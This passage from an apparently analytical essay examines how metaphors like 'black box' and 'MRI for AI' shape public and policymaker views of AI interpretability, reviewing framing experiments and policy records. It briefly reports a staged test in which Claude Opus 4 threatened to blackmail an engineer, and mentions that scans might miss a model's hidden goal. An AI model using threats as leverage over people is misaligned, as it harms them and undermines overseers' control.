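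The result for the technologist fits poorly with the claim that human-like language protects developers. The language protected the person using the system, while the system's maker got more of the blame. In the art story, however, the technologist and the artist were different people. When a company both builds and runs a model, as Anthropic does with Claude, it isn't clear whether the company resembles the technologist or the artist.

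### "How they think" or "the mechanisms behind them"

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing the language of thoughts and minds. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version of each set used human-like language, saying, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer version had the same substance but said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

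Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, AI's effect on work, the value of safety testing, and whether AI is good for society. The estimated effect of the wording was the difference between the two groups' changes:

$$\hat{\delta} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}})_{\text{human-like}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}})_{\text{plain}}.$$

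Hou and colleagues analysed their results using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it has an effect of the kind the researchers considered plausible. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

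When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which was how people thought AI will compare with human teachers. Human-like wording made no clear difference to what people thought of safety testing or how much responsibility they gave developers. It also didn't lead people to use more human-like language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot.

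A null result could mean that people's views on AI are too settled for any short text to change, so Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The first result is solid because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. The second is weaker because they changed the questions about testing between the two surveys and didn't compare this group's answers with those of people who had read the other articles. The new questions may themselves have drawn more pessimistic answers. That problem doesn't affect the main experiment, which compared groups that answered the same questions.

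The main comparison had 718 people, about 360 in each group. By the formula above, that is enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, about twice the typical effect of a metaphor. The experiment is good evidence that one sitting with human-like language doesn't greatly change people's opinions of AI. It can't rule out a small shift, or a larger one after years of reading that models think, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

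Those years of exposure would be hard to study in an experiment, so some researchers ask people which metaphors they already use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI to learn about attitudes that people find hard to state directly. Such a survey can show that people who call AI a thief feel differently about it from people who call it a tool, but not that the word caused the feeling, because someone who already fears for their job has a good reason to choose "thief".

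### Legislators and other officials

Almost all the participants in these experiments were lay people, mostly recruited online or from universities. Thibodeau and Boroditsky used students and then workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Khadpe and colleagues used the same site, and Hou and colleagues used a similar one called Prolific. We can learn little from these samples about how metaphors would affect a senator's adviser who has a week to prepare a hearing on AI.

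Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how US state legislators reacted to different ways of presenting AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Stories about its social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information, and seemed to help legislators learn about the subject quickly. This is some evidence that officials respond to more than technical information. But a story about someone harmed by an algorithm contains facts and an argument as well as a style, so the result doesn't show whether calling a method an "MRI" would affect a legislator.

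Most experiments on the public's policy preferences vary what people are told about AI, whereas an experiment on metaphor has to keep the information the same. For instance, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to see AI's environmental impact presented as either positive or negative.

Officials could be more or less susceptible to these metaphors than the public. They could be less susceptible because party affiliation made more difference than the metaphor in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2015 data on crime, and legislators have stronger party loyalties than most people. They also have staff who can read more than the headline. But neither party has a traditional position on sparse autoencoders, and a busy official may have only the metaphor to go on, much like the people in Langer's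 first study.

### From crime and chatbots to interpretability

None of these experiments tested "microscope", "MRI" or "reading thoughts" in a report of an interpretability result. Hou and colleagues came closest, because "think" was among the words they changed, but they changed how the articles described AI systems, not methods for studying them. Microscopes and MRI scanners aren't human-like, so an experiment on human-like language provides little evidence about the effects of those metaphors.

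Replacing one phrase in an article probably wouldn't do much to change whether readers fear AI, trust it or want to regulate it. Critics who blame such phrases for the public's general view of AI have little experimental support. But a company can't assume that readers will notice an exaggerated metaphor and correct for it, because hardly anyone in the crime experiments thought the metaphor had mattered.

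The study by Hou and colleagues doesn't show that interpretability metaphors are harmless, because it asked whether testing can make AI safer, but not how much of a model researchers can now explain or whether a clean scan would rule out a hidden goal. A reader could finish an article with a false idea of what an "MRI for AI" can detect and still have the same opinion of AI as before. The review by Brugman and colleagues suggests that beliefs of this kind are easier to shift than attitudes.

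It would be equally wrong to apply the large effects from other settings here. Khadpe's participants were judging a service they had just used, and Epstein's were dividing responsibility among characters in a story. The finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations more satisfying looks more relevant to the "brain scan" metaphor, but those explanations were about human behaviour, and readers may not be as impressed by talk of a chatbot's "brain".

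A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could write two reports of the J-space results, one saying that Anthropic can read Claude's thoughts and the other that it can list words Claude is ready to use. Both reports would have to be equally vivid and easy to read, or those qualities might explain any difference in what readers believed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky made this objection to Steen's "Crime is a problem", arguing that it changed how vivid the sentence was as well as removing the metaphor.

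Readers would then answer factual questions, such as whether the method covers most of the model's internal activity and whether it can miss a plan that has no one-word name. The researchers would need about 215 people per version if the metaphor affected these beliefs as strongly as in the 16 political studies, and about 1,300 if the effect were nearer the overall average. They could also mark the answers right or wrong, which they can't do when they ask whether AI is good for society.

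## How policymakers have used these images

Experiments reveal little about how legislators and ministers react to metaphors, but public records show which metaphors people have presented to them and what those people wanted. Most of the well-documented cases involve the "black box" metaphor, which people have used to argue both for and against regulation.

### A problem declared solved

In early November 2023, a few days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to him defending open-source AI, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The signatories wrote that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm made the same claim in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language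 models.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the sentence on a website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so they have an interest in discrediting the firm. But Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made nearly the same claim to the US Senate a month later. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

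The signatories of the letter to Biden included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. Some of them may have paid the sentence little attention. In a blog post about the letter, *Open Source AI* (2023), another signatory, the engineer Colin McNamara, complained that the executive order's broad definitions would hold back open-source developers. The post doesn't mention any advance in explaining models.

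Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Carmack admitted that it was "clearly incorrect", but said "I don't care much about that issue" and that he hadn't proofread the statement. Casado also conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government. The copy of Casado's statement on a Senate website carries no correction.

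### What the claim was holding up

Casado begins the statement by criticising people who warn of human extinction for offering "minimal or no data". Casado gives no data for the claim about the black box either, and doesn't name the advances.

Casado makes this claim at the end of an argument about safety. The argument is that open-source software is secure because thousands of people can read every line and spot the flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". The black box is an obvious objection to extending this argument to AI, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't make them intelligible. The argument therefore works for AI only if someone has worked out how to explain models.

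The most likely candidate for a "recent advance" was Anthropic's October 2023 use of a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in a small, one-layer language model. Few senators would have accepted the literal version of the argument, which is that the public can check much larger models for flaws because researchers can pick out some features in a one-layer model.

A weaker argument for open models still holds. Outsiders can do experiments on an open model that they can't do on a closed one. Nanda and two colleagues, for example, tried the J-lens on Qwen. That is a good reason to allow open models, though it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Casado's other arguments, about competition, academic research and rivalry with China, don't depend on whether models are black boxes.

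A year after the letter, specialists were still impressed by much smaller achievements. In late 2024, many language models claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were most active when it made this mistake. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

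In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper partly blamed Anthropic for the investors' claim, writing that the way the company presented its research "seems to have led" to it. Several commenters thought this was unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had been clear that a lot of work remained. Casper mostly agreed, but suggested that researchers "write defensively" in case somebody with an agenda misuses their claims. Nobody has shown what the investors had read, so Casper's explanation is a guess. In the health news studies, most of the exaggeration was already in the press release. Here the investors seem to have added the most important part themselves, since even Casper says Anthropic admitted in its posts that interpretability wasn't solved.

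### Unknown or unknowable?

Six months after the letter to Biden, British MPs came close to the opposite extreme. *Governance of AI*, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2024, called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses. It said that the reasoning behind a recommendation "may be strictly unknowable", at least for some kinds of AI.

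Calling the way a model reaches its answers "unknowable" supports different policies from calling it "unknown". If nobody can ever find out how a model reaches its answers, governments shouldn't pay for interpretability research, and regulators can only test what models do. Research might help if nobody has found out yet, and a regulator could require companies to do some. Tests are useful however well anyone understands a model. "Strictly unknowable" is too strong as a general description of neural networks, since researchers had already explained some of their parts, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

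Companies can benefit from this confusion. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* distinguishes questions nobody can answer from questions people could answer with enough effort and money. It argues that AI companies cite the black box problem in response to both, and so avoid answering public questions with evidence.

News coverage can blur the same distinction. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer over emails that implied an affair, in a staged test like the one Anthropic later gave Sonnet 4.5. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) quotes Axios reminding readers that the inner workings of such models "are a black box". Salvaggio objects that the phrase refers to the sheer number and complexity of a model's weights, not to a mystery about its moral reasoning. Anthropic couldn't trace how the weights produced the threat, but it knew what was in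 the emails because its staff had set up the test.

In early 2025, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, that developers grow models more than they build them, and that models are "like a child's brain developing" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was explaining why AI is hard to control and why he and others had left OpenAI to develop it more carefully. The literal claim, that developers can't be sure in advance what a model will do, supports his call for care just as well. It also raises the question of why a company would sell something it can't predict, which the comparison to a child makes easier to overlook.

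Amodei also compared models with adults. He said developers can't prove that a model will never do a particular bad thing, just as a quality engineer couldn't guarantee that about a person. Employers hire people without that guarantee, and rely on supervision, contracts and the courts when something goes wrong. A company could therefore use the comparison to defend releasing a model, and a regulator could use it to demand supervision.

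The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used no striking image. It described the inner workings of advanced AI systems as poorly understood and therefore called for research on interpretability. The plan as a whole was meant to speed up American AI, so a government can evidently admit that these systems are poorly understood without wanting to slow their development.

In discussions of inspection, "black box" has a more technical meaning. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and look at its answers, while one with white-box access can also examine its parameters and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, because white-box access lets them attack the model in more ways, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what changes. The argument can be made equally well without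 the metaphor, since both terms refer to what the auditor is allowed to do. "White box" could still mislead a legislator into thinking that the auditor will understand everything inside the model.

### How an analogy can steer law

*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of metaphors in AI policy, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including "black box", "organism" and "brain". It also describes five stages at which an analogy can influence what happens to a technology.

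Metaphors can influence invention and investment in a technology, as well as research into its effects. In the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing an electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and money in the field. Comparing software code to legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study how code affects society.

An analogy can also affect which problems governments take up. Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries helped get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned, but had less success with "killer robots". Once an issue is on the agenda, the analogy can suggest which laws apply. Calling an AI system a "product" suggests that product safety law applies, but that law may not address dangers that arise while a company is still developing the system.

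Lawyers and judges reason by analogy when they apply old laws to new things. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the software as a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the software compared it to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of an artwork, which would make training look much less like copying.

The phrase "MRI for AI" could matter at several of these stages, though its effects are so far hypothetical. It might attract research money or lead officials to expect something like a medical licensing system, with approved scanners and qualified people to read the results. A court might also give an interpretability scan more weight as evidence than its error rates justify, especially since nobody knows those rates yet.

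Maas argues that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for "black box" by itself. But Andreessen Horowitz also made the false factual claim that recent advances had solved the problem.

The evidence that metaphors influence law comes mostly from case histories, where it is hard to separate the metaphor's effect from other influences. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but later versions of the experiment found a much smaller effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, published three years after Maas's review, still repeats the claim that metaphorical framing influences policy preferences.

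### Did any of this change a decision?

The best evidence that an image changed a decision would be successive drafts of a rule, or notes in which officials explain why they changed their minds. The Lords inquiry provides neither, but the committee published the evidence it received and gave reasons for its conclusions.

The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cites Andreessen Horowitz several times, but the committee evidently didn't believe that the black-box problem was solved. It wrote that people call models black boxes because it is "not always possible to trace exactly" how a model gets from an input to an output. Partly because models are hard to interpret, it had doubts about how soon anyone should use them in critical infrastructure, though it thought some improvement within three years was highly likely. Contrary to the firm's hopes, it also wanted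 mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

The committee took more interest in the firm's warning that big AI companies might use fears about risk to create a "government-protected cartel". It recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective" and avoid stifling low-risk open models. Even here, the firm's influence is uncertain, because other witnesses had made similar arguments. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, had also asked for open innovation and competition to be "an explicit policy objective".

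The argument about competition was still in use when the Lords debated the report in November 2024. The committee's chair urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI, citing innovation and competition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024). The case for open models therefore did not depend on the false claim.

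Casado's statement to the Senate doesn't seem to have settled anything either. It was one of the submissions to a forum on AI risk led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. One was that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, "but only if" the leading developers changed their approach. That condition suggests he didn't think open models were already safe.

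The Commons committee called the reasoning of some AI systems "strictly unknowable". This language may have helped put the problem at the top of the committee's list, but it had little visible effect on the main recommendation. According to Wired-Gov, the MPs supported the existing British approach, in which each industry's regulator deals with AI in its own field, and said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers.
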